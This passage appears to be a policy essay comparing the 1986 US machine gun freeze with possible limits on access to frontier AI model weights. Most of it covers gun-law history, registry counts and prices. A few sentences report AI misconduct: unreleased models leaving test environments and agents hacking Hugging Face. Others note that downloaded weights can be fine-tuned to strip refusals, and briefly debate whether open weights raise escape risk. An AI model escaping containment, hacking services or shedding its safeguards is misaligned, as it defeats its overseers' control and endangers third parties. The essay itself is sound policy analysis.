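# The 1986 US Machine Gun Freeze as a Model for Closing Access to Frontier AI Model Weights

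## What is being compared?

Since 19 May 1986, a private person in the United States may own a machine gun only if someone lawfully possessed that gun before that date. Owners may still sell these guns with federal approval. A freeze is a rule of this kind, under which existing registered items stay lawful but no new ones can be added. The cut-off date is the day that determines which items qualify.

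Some officials and researchers want to limit access to the weights of frontier AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine what it does, and they are stored in ordinary computer files. Some developers keep those files private, while others put them on the internet for anyone to download. A registry and a cut-off date closed the civilian stock of machine guns. Whether they could also close access to weights depends a good deal on how weights differ from guns.

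### The gun and its record

The legal definition of a machine gun is broader than the everyday one. Under the National Firearms Act (NFA), the 1934 law that taxes and registers machine guns and some other weapons, a machine gun is any weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". The definition, in the United States Code's *General Provisions and Exemptions* (2023), also covers a weapon that an owner could readily restore to firing that way. The frame or receiver, which houses the firing mechanism, counts as a machine gun by itself. So does a part whose sole purpose is to convert another gun into one, and so does a collection of parts from which someone could assemble a machine gun, if one person has them all.

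The 1986 Act that brought the freeze also extended the legal definition of a machine gun to single conversion parts, which make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. In their *Comments to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Attorneys General of Illinois, Massachusetts and other states quote ATF, the federal firearms bureau, as saying that conversion devices count as machine guns "even when not installed". Anyone drafting a rule for AI models must similarly decide what counts as a regulated model.

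The federal registry, the National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record, covers every NFA weapon in the country except those the US government holds. Each entry identifies the weapon, the date of registration, and the name and address of the person entitled to possess it. The maker must mark each gun with a serial number that can't be readily removed or altered. Manufacturers register each gun they make, and a longstanding regulation gives them until the end of the next business day to do so. A seller needs approval before a gun changes hands, and that approval transfers the registration to the buyer. The registry therefore links each physical weapon to one holder at any given time.

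In 1986 Congress made it illegal to transfer or possess a machine gun, with exceptions for government bodies and for guns lawfully possessed before 19 May of that year (eCFR, *Transfer and possession of machine guns*). The Attorneys General of Illinois, Massachusetts and other states describe the law as "freezing the civilian stock of machine guns".

### The weights, and how people make and change them

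A language model takes in text, runs a long calculation using its weights, and produces more text. The weights come from a training program rather than being written by hand. The program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, or token, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over text that can run to trillions of tokens, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US Commerce Department's NTIA.

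*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored in a file. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, that file would take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

Running the model takes more hardware than storing it. To answer at a useful speed, a machine has to hold the weights in the fast memory of specialised chips, and two terabytes is too much for one chip. Users can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely (quantization), but a very large model still needs a cluster of chips and people who know how to operate it. Users can rent the cluster from a cloud company. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the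 Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that the largest downloadable models take substantial computing power and expertise to run or modify.

People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change its weights. Fine-tuning can use the same arithmetic as the original training, but it starts from the trained weights and usually needs far less data. NTIA found that customizing a model this way typically takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical text, while someone else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing to help with an attack.

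In distillation, by contrast, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that the new model acquires similar abilities. The new model has its own weights, and the developer never needs access to the original's. Being able to query the original can be enough. The United States and China are currently in dispute over this practice. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. Guns have no equivalent, because observing a machine gun in use does not give the observer one.

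### Who holds the file

A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, and closed-weight if they stay with the developer or with hosts the developer has chosen. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, without which outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The weights matter most for a freeze because a person needs them to run and alter the model. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball draws much the same line, distinguishing open-weights release from "hosted inference", in which users reach a model through an interface.

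Suppose only the developer has the weights. Everyone else gets hosted access, sending requests to the operator's servers and receiving answers without holding the weights themselves. The operator can monitor use, refuse customers, fix a fault for all users at once, or shut the service down. A freeze would then apply to a single known holder and aim to stop the weights from spreading further. It would not make the developer's own copy safe. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes unreleased models that left their test environments and OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

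Developers may also let other companies run a closed model in their own data centres. Each of these hosts has a working copy, so a freeze would need a list of approved hosts and a standard for joining it. A short-lived US export rule of January 2025 is a partial precedent. The rule, summarised in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, barred exports of the most powerful closed weights to countries under arms embargo. In other foreign countries, only companies headquartered in a favoured group of countries could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. Approved hosts would be roughly equivalent to the exempt holders under the machine gun law, which are the government bodies and licensed businesses that may still acquire new guns.

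The rule exempted open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models from Mistral and DeepSeek. These models are hard to control because the developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Mistral released one model, Mixtral 8x7b, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, more than half of the commercially available foundation models in 2025 were open-weight.

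A legislature that copied the 1986 pattern would forbid the publication of new models but grandfather these published ones, meaning it would exempt them because they already existed lawfully when the ban took effect. The machine guns that Congress grandfathered were registered, with a serial number and a holder's name on file, whereas nobody has counted the copies of the published AI models. If the legislature outlawed the published models as well, no lawful stock would remain, and the gun law would no longer be much of a guide.

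### Why close access, and why not

The harms that people most want to prevent are attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and large-scale hacking. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards combine filters around a hosted service with training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Anyone running downloaded weights can leave out the filters and use fine-tuning to undo the refusals, and the developer will not see it happen. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safety training accidentally, and that a developer who discovers a flaw cannot make users install the fix.

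NTIA framed the danger of publishing weights as marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. Users also bypass closed models' safeguards through prompting. Because the biggest models are hard to run, Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But one well-funded group can fine-tune a model and pass the result to others, who can then rent the machines to run it.

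Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, accepts most of the danger but would still wait before restricting open weights. Alexander estimates that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also puts the gap at several months. That leaves some time to see a dangerous ability coming. Alexander also expects governments to act quickly after a first, limited disaster. This is plausible for hacking, because attacks are constant and the early ones would serve as a warning. It is much less plausible for biological attacks, which are so rare that, as Alexander concedes, AI might go from slightly useful to enormously useful between one attempt and the next. Waiting is even riskier under a freeze, because any dangerous model published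 before the cut-off date would remain legal.

Writers agree less about whether open weights make AI systems more likely to escape human control. Alexander thinks nobody can permanently secure an open model against this, because anyone can retrain it. Tse and colleagues leave the risk out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release.

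Open weights also have benefits that people already use. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often need the weights themselves, and outside auditors can check a developer's claims without asking permission. Banks and hospitals can run a model on their own machines and keep confidential data there. Speakers of languages that the big companies neglect can fine-tune a model for themselves, and network defenders can adapt one to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems. Open weights also spread power, because users who hold the file do not depend on a handful of companies for access, prices or permission. Many supporters consider this the most important benefit.

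Hosted access could preserve some of this. A developer could give vetted researchers access to the weights, as NTIA discusses, and a company can sell fine-tuning as a service. But users would lose offline use and independence from the host. The dispute is mainly over the most capable models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which publishes no frontier weights, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", as SiliconANGLE reported, and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights.

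### A comparison without a campaign

No published proposal appears to take the 1986 statute as a model for AI law, so this comparison tests a hypothetical. Writers on AI governance usually draw on other precedents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, borrow licensing ideas from the regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power. Some writers advocate registries for AI models, including McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) in *AI Model Registries*, but their purpose is to inform governments about frontier models, which doesn't require closing access to them. The Carnegie Endowment's plan for registering large models (2023) used the registration of corporations, securities dealers, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens as precedents.

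Some writers have compared AI to guns. Lee (2025) argues in *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?* that the law should govern powerful models as weapons, and proposes national licences for their use, but does not mention the machine gun freeze. *OSD 384*, a gun-rights newsletter from Open Source Defense, instead argues that people should defend access to AI as they defend the right to bear arms. As far as Alexander could tell in the Astral Codex Ten essay, nobody was openly leading a campaign for even a plain ban on open weights. Opponents of a ban include Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, which joined other companies in signing a letter in summer 2026 against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*).

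In 1986, Congress had to deal with machine guns that private people already lawfully owned, and a government that wanted to close access to open weights today would start from much the same position. The nuclear precedents mostly lack this similarity, because few private people ever held a bomb or the material for one.

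## How did the 1986 law close the civilian stock of machine guns?

Congress closed the civilian stock in two steps. In 1968 it stopped people from registering machine guns they already had, and in 1986 it stopped civilians from registering newly made ones. Both steps relied on a registry that Congress had created in 1934 as part of a tax.

### The tax and the registry

The National Firearms Act imposed a $200 tax on making or transferring a machine gun. According to *National Firearms Act*, ATF's history of the law, Congress meant the tax to discourage or eliminate trade in weapons it associated with gangland crime, not to raise revenue, and $200 seemed severe enough to do it. Robert Spitzer, a political scientist who studies gun law, told NPR that machine gun sales plummeted afterwards and that few of the guns were in circulation by 1986.

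Inflation weakened the tax, though. It is still $200 for a machine gun, and consumer prices rose about eightfold between 1934 and 1986. By then an M16, the army's automatic rifle, cost within $100 of the AR-15, its semi-automatic counterpart, according to the gun magazine Recoil. Anyone who passed the checks and paid the tax could register a new machine gun in a state that allowed it, and there was no limit on the total number registered.

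### How the registry closed to old guns

The 1934 Act also required people who already had an unregistered weapon to register it. For many of them, registering amounted to a confession, because the requirement applied to people whose weapons had changed hands in breach of the Act, and the Treasury could pass their details to state prosecutors. Miles Haynes, whom police caught in 1965 with an unregistered short-barrelled shotgun, argued that the requirement violated his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court agreed, seven to one, in *Haynes v. United States* (1968). ATF's history describes the Act after that ruling as "virtually unenforceable".

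Congress repaired the National Firearms Act later the same year, in the Gun Control Act. Prosecutors could no longer use a registration as evidence that the registrant had broken the law before or at the time of filing. Congress also removed both the duty and the opportunity for possessors to register their guns. Since then a maker, manufacturer or importer can enter a gun in the registry, and so can a police agency that has seized one, but someone who merely has an unregistered gun cannot. A ruling that protected the owners of unregistered guns had therefore led Congress to permanently bar them from registering those guns. The Supreme Court upheld the repaired Act in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

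Congress gave owners one last chance to register their weapons in 1968. Under section 207 of the Gun Control Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code (2011), anyone with an unregistered weapon had thirty days from the start of November to register it. The amnesty ended on 1 December, according to an audit of the registry by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ National Firearms Registration* (2007). Any weapon still unregistered became contraband. Military Trader's *Rapid Fire* reports that owners registered more than 50,000 firearms that month, a count that includes every kind of NFA weapon and not only machine guns.

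The 1968 law allowed the government to declare further amnesties of up to 90 days each. It had declared none by the time ATF wrote *Registration of NFA Firearms*, an undated handbook chapter. The chapter says ATF refused requests mainly because an amnesty could jeopardise pending investigations and prosecutions.

Collectors still ask for an amnesty, and they disagree with some lawyers about whether the power to declare one survived 1986. Shea argues in *Small Arms Review* that it did, because Congress normally repeals or expressly overrides provisions it no longer wants. Even if the power survived, the 1986 law exempts only guns that someone lawfully possessed before the cut-off date, and an unregistered gun was contraband on that date. An amnesty might therefore put such a gun in the registry and still leave its owner in breach of the ban.

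The 1968 law also limited imports of NFA weapons to those for government use, for research, or for use as models or sales samples by licensed businesses. From then on, private buyers could get new machine guns only if they were made in the United States.

### How the ban closed it to new ones

The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 added subsection (o) to section 922 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. The subsection makes it "unlawful for any person to transfer or possess a machinegun". It exempts possession "by or under the authority of" a government body, as well as guns "lawfully possessed before the date this subsection takes effect".

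The tax law connects subsection (o) to the registry, which the subsection does not mention. It requires ATF to deny any application to make or transfer a gun that the applicant could not legally possess. Once possessing a new machine gun was a crime, ATF had to refuse every private application to make one.

The ban's reach also depended on how ATF and the courts read the phrase "under the authority of" in its exception. A private owner with an approved federal form could claim to hold a gun under the authority of the United States, and on that reading the registry would have stayed open. The argument had some basis, because the exception has to cover military contractors, who possess guns before selling them to the government. But it would have made the ban almost redundant, because unregistered machine guns were already illegal. ATF rejected the argument, as did a federal appeals court in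 *Farmer v. Higgins* (1990), which limited the exception to cases that the government authorises for the benefit of government bodies. Every appeals court to examine the exception since then has read it just as narrowly, according to *United States v. Kittson* (2025), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

Closing the stock required both the registry and the ban. Licensed manufacturers added new guns to the registry until May 1986, and could have continued without the ban. If there had been no registry, prosecutors would have had to prove that each gun had not been lawfully owned before the cut-off date, because the ban exempted guns that had been. A gun made in 1987 to a 1985 design looks the same as one made in 1985, so its owner could claim it was older. The registry rules out that defence because no private person could lawfully possess an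 unregistered machine gun in 1986.

For some years it was unclear whether the two laws could both apply to new machine guns. A federal court in Illinois reasoned in 1991 that the government could no longer collect tax on them, so the duty to register them had lost its basis in the power to tax. *United States v. Ferguson*, decided in 1992, repeated the reasoning but found that it did not apply to the guns in nine of the counts, because the grandfather clause covered them. Several appeals courts later rejected the Illinois argument. Even where the argument succeeded, possessing a new gun remained a crime under the ban.

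### Three guns under the rules

The 1986 law lets civilians keep and trade machine guns that someone lawfully possessed before the cut-off date of 19 May 1986. Private owners still sell these registered guns to each other with ATF's approval, and dealers call them transferable machine guns. People nevertheless often describe the law as a ban on selling machine guns to civilians, and the Ninth Circuit wrote in *Kittson*, quoting one of its own earlier cases, that outside a few government-related uses machine guns "largely exist on the black market". ATF's handbook is closer when it describes the ban as generally covering guns made on or after 19 May 1986, but the ban also covers older guns that nobody lawfully possessed before that date.

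A collector who bought a receiver that a manufacturer registered in 1985 can still sell it today. The seller files a form with ATF and pays the $200 transfer tax, and the buyer supplies fingerprints and photographs. ATF refuses the transfer if the buyer's possession would break federal, state or local law. Because the receiver is legally the machine gun, each owner can replace the worn parts around it.

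Now suppose the same factory made an identical receiver in June 1986. The factory could lawfully make it and had to register it. Under the eCFR, the receiver may then go only to a federal, state or local government body, to a licensed dealer who needs a sample to show police or military customers, or abroad with an export licence. A dealer who goes out of business must first pass it to a government body or another qualified licensee. It can never go to the collector who owns the earlier receiver, although both are in the registry.

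The third gun is a war trophy that a soldier brought home in 1945 and never registered. The family's last chance to register it was November 1968. By 1986 it was contraband, so nobody lawfully possessed it on the cut-off date, and the ban applies to it as well. The soldier's grandchildren can't register it, sell it or keep it. They can surrender it to a police force, which may register it, but only for official use.

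Daniel Kittson, the defendant in the Ninth Circuit's case, arranged the sale of a Russian machine gun from the Second World War to an undercover federal agent, while acknowledging that nobody could lawfully transfer it. Kittson argued that because the buyer was a federal agent, the sale was a transfer to the United States, which the government exception allows. The court rejected this argument and upheld his conviction, for which he had received 27 months in prison.

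### Thirty-nine days

Apart from the ban, the 1986 Act was a victory for gun owners because it loosened much of the Gun Control Act. The Senate passed its version by 79 votes to 15 in July 1985. According to the lawyer's website Arms and the Law, the House leadership hoped to keep the bill in the Judiciary Committee, but Harold Volkmer, a Missouri Democrat, organised a petition to force it out. The committee then sent the House a much weaker bill, and Volkmer moved to replace it with the original. Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 507* (1986) records a vote of 286 to 136 for Volkmer's text on 10 April.

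Near the end of the debate, William Hughes, a New Jersey Democrat, offered the machine gun ban as an amendment. In the recording that NPR broadcast, Hughes asks for a chance to explain it with three minutes left. Charles Rangel, who was presiding, calls for a voice vote, hears shouts on both sides and declares that the ayes have it. NRA-ILA (1999), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, maintains that the amendment had apparently lost and that the vote took place late at night with most members absent. NPR reports that enough Democrats were there to pass it and that nobody objected to a voice vote. Voice votes are not tallied, so the record does not show which account is correct.

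The House then passed the whole bill 292 to 130. Few people seem to have noticed what Hughes had achieved. A roundup of votes in the Los Angeles Times (1986) called the House's decision to keep the ban on interstate handgun sales the anti-gun lobby's "only victory" of the two days.

The Senate could have removed the ban after the disputed vote, but any change would have sent the bill back to the House, and its supporters had already waited for years. On 6 May Senator Orrin Hatch promised to fight every amendment because, he said, the people proposing them hoped to kill the bill by delay (Congressional Record, *Senate Consideration of the House Bill & Passage of S.2414*, 1986). The NRA had also decided to accept the ban rather than risk losing the bill. Warren Cassidy, who then ran its lobbying arm, told NPR that a colleague, Wayne LaPierre, pushed hard to let the ban stand, and that some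 members never forgave Cassidy for agreeing. Police objected to other parts of the bill, and after hours of negotiation the NRA agreed not to oppose amendments addressing those objections, according to *Gun Shows in America*, a history by the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group. The Senate put those amendments in a separate bill. It accepted the House's text with the ban intact, and President Reagan signed it on 19 May.

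The ban took effect as soon as the Act was signed, although most of the Act took effect 180 days later. Anyone who followed Congress still had 39 days' notice between the House vote and the signature, and the registry was open throughout that time.

Licensed manufacturers were in the best position to use those weeks. A private person who wanted to make a machine gun had to pay the tax and wait for ATF's approval before starting, while a licensed manufacturer could make the guns first, even just the bare receivers, and register them afterwards by filing a notice.

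No one seems to have published a count of the guns registered in those 39 days. ATF could probably work one out from the registration dates, although the inspector general found that searches can miss older records with empty fields. The last day is also slightly uncertain. One decision quoted in *Kittson* gives it as Friday, 16 May, whereas the regulation covers guns lawfully possessed at any time before Monday, 19 May. Congress could have prevented a rush by setting the cut-off at the day of the House vote, but that would have outlawed guns that people had registered lawfully in the meantime.

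### Canada's closed class of owners

When Canada prohibited automatic weapons in 1978, it let people who had already registered one keep it, as Congress later did. But Canada's Firearms Act limits ownership to people who have owned such a weapon continuously since 1 January 1978, and they may sell only to each other. Because nobody new can join this group, its youngest members are now elderly.

In October 2022 the Canadian government used a similar method for handguns. Owners may keep their registered handguns but can no longer sell or give them to private individuals outside a few exempt groups, such as competitors in Olympic shooting events. Parliament wrote the rule into statute the following year. When an owner dies, the heirs generally cannot inherit the gun for their own use and must pass it to an exempt person or business, have it deactivated, or hand it in.

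Under both Canadian rules, the private stock shrinks as owners die and will eventually all but disappear. In the United States, by contrast, a transferable machine gun can pass from one owner to the next for as long as it lasts, so the stock shrinks only when someone destroys, loses, exports or surrenders a gun. The American version also pushes up prices, because it lets new buyers compete for a supply that cannot grow.

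### What the design relied on

The American freeze depended on five conditions, and the most basic was that officials could tell one gun from another. A serial number on the metal receiver works well for this. If the number in the registry is slightly wrong, the owner sends ATF a photograph or rubbing of the markings, and ATF corrects the entry.

The freeze also needed a usable list before the cut-off date, though the list could contain some errors. The registry was 52 years old in 1986, and ATF had computerised it in 1983. In the inspector general's survey, 139 of 299 ATF investigators reported that the registry and a dealer's inventory disagreed always or most of the time, and 133 said that the registry was usually or always the one in error. The software sometimes created two records for one weapon or listed the wrong owner. Yet the inspector general found no case in which such an error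 had led to a wrongful prosecution or seizure, partly because owners must keep their own proof of registration and could usually settle a discrepancy by producing it. The same 1986 Act forbids federal regulators to set up any new system for registering firearms, which prevents them from creating a similar list for ordinary guns.

The freeze could work only if machine guns were hard to copy. Owning a registered machine gun does not help much in making a second one, which still takes metal, tools and skill and carries the risk of prison. Each illegal gun had to come from a workshop or a theft, so each grandfathered gun added only one gun to the lawful stock. Cheap conversion devices have since badly weakened this condition.

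New production also had to be detectable. Lawful manufacturers hold licences, report what they make and admit inspectors. Illegal manufacturers have to find buyers, and undercover agents have posed as buyers for decades. Agents who find a suspicious gun can ask for a check against the registry. In 2007 a check usually took two to three days, or at most one day in urgent cases.

Finally, the closure depended on exempt holders not passing their guns to civilians. Police forces and licensed businesses have continued to acquire new machine guns since 1986, and each of those guns would be worth far more if it could be sold to civilians. ATF's rules therefore also restrict transfers after the first sale. A police force that registers a seized machine gun may transfer it only to another government body, and may not trade it to a dealer for other equipment. A dealer who wants a sample must show that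 a government customer needs to see it.

That last rule is open to abuse, since a dealer needs only a cooperative official to write the letter. The law firm Wiley's *ATF Proposes Streamlining Machine Gun Transfer Procedures for Licensees* (2026) reported that ATF proposed changes to the procedure on 6 May 2026. The revised text requires a signed request for a particular gun on official letterhead, and requires ATF to confirm with the signer that it is genuine.

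## Has the stock stayed closed?

The stock of machine guns that civilians may own has stayed closed for forty years and has probably shrunk a little. The total number of registered machine guns has kept rising because government bodies and licensed businesses still acquire new ones, so anyone who mistakes that total for the civilian number will think the freeze has failed.

### Counting the guns

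The earliest firm count of transferable guns is 182,619, from November 2007. *182,619*, Brown's 2010 article for collectors, takes its title from that number, which ATF reached after an extensive audit of the registry. A trade group, the National Firearms Act Trade and Collectors Association, then pressed ATF for years to release a newer figure. The group won on appeal under the freedom of information law, and the gun website The Truth About Guns published the result. On 24 February 2016 the registry held 175,977 transferable guns. It also held 17,020 dealer samples that predate the ban but that only licensed dealers could own, and 297,667 restricted guns that exempt holders have registered since the ban.

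ATF regularly publishes a single figure for all registered machine guns. The figure was 699,977 in *National Firearms Act Registered Weapons by State (May 2019)* (2019) and 741,146 in *National Firearms Act Registered Weapons by State (May 2021)* (2021). It had reached 782,958 by May 2024, according to *Firearms Commerce in the United States* (2024).

| Date | What the figure covers | Machine guns |
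| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2007 | Transferable | 182,619 |
| February 2016 | Transferable | 175,977 |
| February 2016 | Older dealer samples | 17,020 |
| February 2016 | Restricted | 297,667 |
| May 2019 | All registered | 699,977 |
| May 2021 | All registered | 741,146 |
| May 2024 | All registered | 782,958 |

These figures don't form a consistent series. The three categories of 2016 add up to 490,664. If the later totals measured the same thing, the registry would have gained about 65,000 machine guns a year until May 2019, then about 21,000 a year until 2021 and 14,000 a year until 2024. Such an abrupt slowdown is unlikely, so the published totals probably include guns that the 2016 release left out. The 2016 figures also came with a warning about a margin of error, because staff had entered records by hand in separate systems.

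The published total is also a poor guide to how many guns are in private hands. In May 2024 it included 26,469 machine guns in the District of Columbia, where no business had paid the yearly tax that NFA dealers and manufacturers owe. New Jersey had 52,312 machine guns, more than Texas, although only 24 businesses had paid the tax in New Jersey and 1,921 had in Texas. Police forces and other government bodies presumably hold most of the guns in the District and New Jersey. The law also treats receivers and conversion parts as machine guns, so each of these counts includes some items that are not complete weapons.

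Comparing ATF's published totals with each other is safer. The total rose by almost 83,000 in the five years to May 2024. Nobody could lawfully add a new gun to the civilian stock in that time, so, apart from corrections to old records, the growth must have come from exempt holders.

The transferable count, by contrast, fell by 6,642 between the 2007 audit and February 2016, or about 0.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the stock would take about 150 years to halve. Part of the fall may reflect corrected records, but guns do leave the stock. Brown describes a widow who asked the local ATF office to collect and destroy her late husband's nearly 100 transferable machine guns, and police confiscate guns from owners who break the law. Brown also gives an unsourced estimate that about 250,000 guns were available to the public in May 1986. If that is right, the stock fell much faster in the first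 two decades, but the audit may simply have corrected a bad estimate.

The freeze also left the class of exempt holders open to newcomers. ATF listed 15,022 importers, manufacturers and dealers of NFA weapons for tax year 2023, though it may have counted some firms at several addresses. Revenue from the yearly tax on these businesses rose from $4.3 million in 2013 to $10.1 million in 2023. Silencers probably attracted most of these businesses, and the registry now holds 3.5 million silencers. Still, a person who wants to handle new machine guns can go into the business if there are government customers to supply. Anyone designing a freeze on AI weights that exempted approved hosts would also have to decide whether to limit the number of hosts.

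### How reliable are the records?

All these counts depend on the registry, and the most detailed public examination of it is almost twenty years old. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reviewed the registry in 2007, after gun owners complained to members of Congress that errors in it could lead to unjust convictions. Reviewers surveyed the ATF investigators who inspect licensed gun businesses, interviewed registry staff, agents and trade representatives, and analysed ATF's data. Of the investigators surveyed, 139 (46.5 per cent) regularly found discrepancies between the registry and dealers' inventories.

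A dealer may hold hundreds of NFA weapons, and a single bad entry among them counts as a discrepancy, so the 46.5 per cent figure is not the share of records that were wrong. Dealers' guns also change hands more often than collectors' guns, which gives clerks more chances to make a mistake. Only six of the 299 investigators thought the dealer was at fault most of the time, and none thought the dealer was always at fault.

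The inspector general traced the errors to poor management and old software. The head of the registry office had inherited an undated procedures manual in 2005, and none of the staff interviewed had received a copy. New employees learned the work from colleagues and supervisors, who did not all do it the same way. ATF had not modified the database's programming since 1997. If a clerk changed the entry for one weapon on a form that listed several, the software applied the change to all of them. In March 2007, 61 discrepancy reports from investigators were waiting to be handled, and the one employee assigned to them worked on them part-time.

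The review found no wrongful prosecutions or seizures, and the trade association supplied no examples when asked for cases among its members. But prosecutions were rare, and between 2000 and 2006 prosecutors charged only 15 licensed businesses with NFA violations alone. The review's finding is more convincing for dealers than for private owners, because ATF checks dealers' stock against the registry but doesn't routinely inspect private owners' guns.

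It is hard to tell whether the records have improved, because nobody seems to have repeated the survey. Electronic filing has probably helped. The inspector general expected it to reduce data-entry errors, and although ATF had suspended it for lack of money, it is now in use. In May 2026 ATF took an average of 25 days to process electronic applications from trusts, according to a comment by the gun-control groups Everytown, GIFFORDS Law Center and Brady (2026). But the registry grew from almost 2 million weapons in 2007 to 8.7 million in 2024, and in 2023 ATF processed forms covering 3.5 million weapons, more than three times as many as in 2013. Even a lower error rate could therefore leave more wrong entries than before.

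Most registry errors, such as a misspelt name or an old address, do not threaten the freeze because they do not change whether a gun falls before or after the cut-off date. But an entry that wrongly classed a restricted gun as transferable would add a gun to the civilian stock, and its holder could make a lot of money.

### What a closed stock does to prices

Dealers now commonly ask tens of thousands of dollars for a transferable M16, which in 1986 cost little more than an AR-15. There is no official record of how the price rose, because the tax on each sale is a flat $200 and ATF has no need to know what the buyer paid.

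In most markets, high prices attract new supply, but the ban prevents this. Without it, a factory would make thousands of M16 receivers for collectors, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of production. Instead, collectors have to buy from existing owners, so the price rises until enough would-be buyers give up. Most of the money pays for the gun's place in the registry, because a collector can't legally own an identical receiver made in June 1986, just after the ban.

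Because supply is fixed, the price rises and falls directly with demand. Brown saw "many great deals" for buyers in the weak economy of 2010, even though the stock was shrinking.

High prices encourage owners to look after their guns and paperwork, which helps the stock last. They also give owners a financial interest in the freeze. Brown urges collectors to join the trade association and protect their "investment", but he also hopes for another amnesty, which would add guns to the stock and probably lower the value of existing ones. Reopening the registry to new guns would lower it far more. Someone who pays $30,000 for an old rifle is therefore betting that neither legislators nor judges will soon lift the ban.

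### West Virginia's plan to sell machine guns

In February 2026, two West Virginia state senators tried to get around the ban through its exception for states. *Senate Bill 1071* (Rose and Maynard, 2026) would create an Office of Public Defense within the State Police to buy new machine guns and sell them to anyone eligible to own a firearm. Its stock would include M16-type rifles, MP5-type submachine guns and M249-type light machine guns. Buyers would pass a background check, collect their guns at a State Police headquarters and pay a $250 surcharge, plus up to $50 for administration.

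The bill relied on the wording of the exception, which covers transfers "to or by" a state and possession under a state's authority. It declared that each sale would be a transfer by West Virginia and that each buyer would possess the gun under the state's authority. The first claim is plausible on a literal reading, because the seller would be the State Police, a state agency.

However, appeals courts since *Farmer v. Higgins* have limited the exception to cases that benefit government bodies. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this. Its opening findings present armed residents as helping to defend the state, and cite civilians who patrolled the coast during the Second World War. A court would probably have doubted that argument, because the bill did not require buyers to join a militia, train or answer a call from the governor, and it let them resell the gun through the office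 for a $275 fee.

If the plan had worked, it would have reopened the stock well beyond West Virginia, since other states could have copied it. The bill put no limit on the number of guns, and it barred the office from destroying any that still worked.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 2 March, but it went no further because the Senate's president, Randy Smith, declined to receive the committee's report. Coyne (2026) reports in *Smith shoots straight, takes full responsibility* that Smith, a Republican like the lead sponsor, called the bill "poorly drafted" and took sole responsibility for stopping it. After consulting several lawyers, members of the NRA and the state's main gun-rights group, he concluded that the bill would fail in the lower house and lose in court. The committee's own lawyer had found no case that allowed a state to transfer machine guns to private citizens.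 Another Republican senator warned that the bill could force state troopers to break the law.

Gun Owners of America, the national group that had helped write the bill, campaigned against Smith's decision. Smith complained that senators had received threats, but invited the group to try again in 2027 and submit the bill earlier. The plan will not go ahead in 2026 but could return in the next session.

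### Federal rules for exempt holders

ATF's 2026 proposal on dealers' samples is a much smaller change, because it would not let any private person own a new machine gun. Everytown, Giffords and Brady nevertheless objected to it on 6 July 2026 as one of more than half a dozen proposals they think would weaken the NFA's rules. Another proposal would let someone who converts an ordinary gun into an NFA weapon keep the original maker's serial number instead of adding a new marking. ATF conceded that this could make some weapons harder to trace. ATF does not appear to have issued a final rule on dealer transfers by early December 2026.

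### The Second Amendment challenges

Defendants have also asked the courts to strike down the ban itself. The most recent major ruling came on 1 September 2026 from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania. The case began when federal agents intercepted a package of silencers from China and searched Joseph Berger's home. They found thirteen fully automatic guns, mostly AK-47 variants, and evidence that Berger and his father had bought conversion parts. Berger pleaded guilty but kept the right to argue on appeal that the Second Amendment protected his guns.

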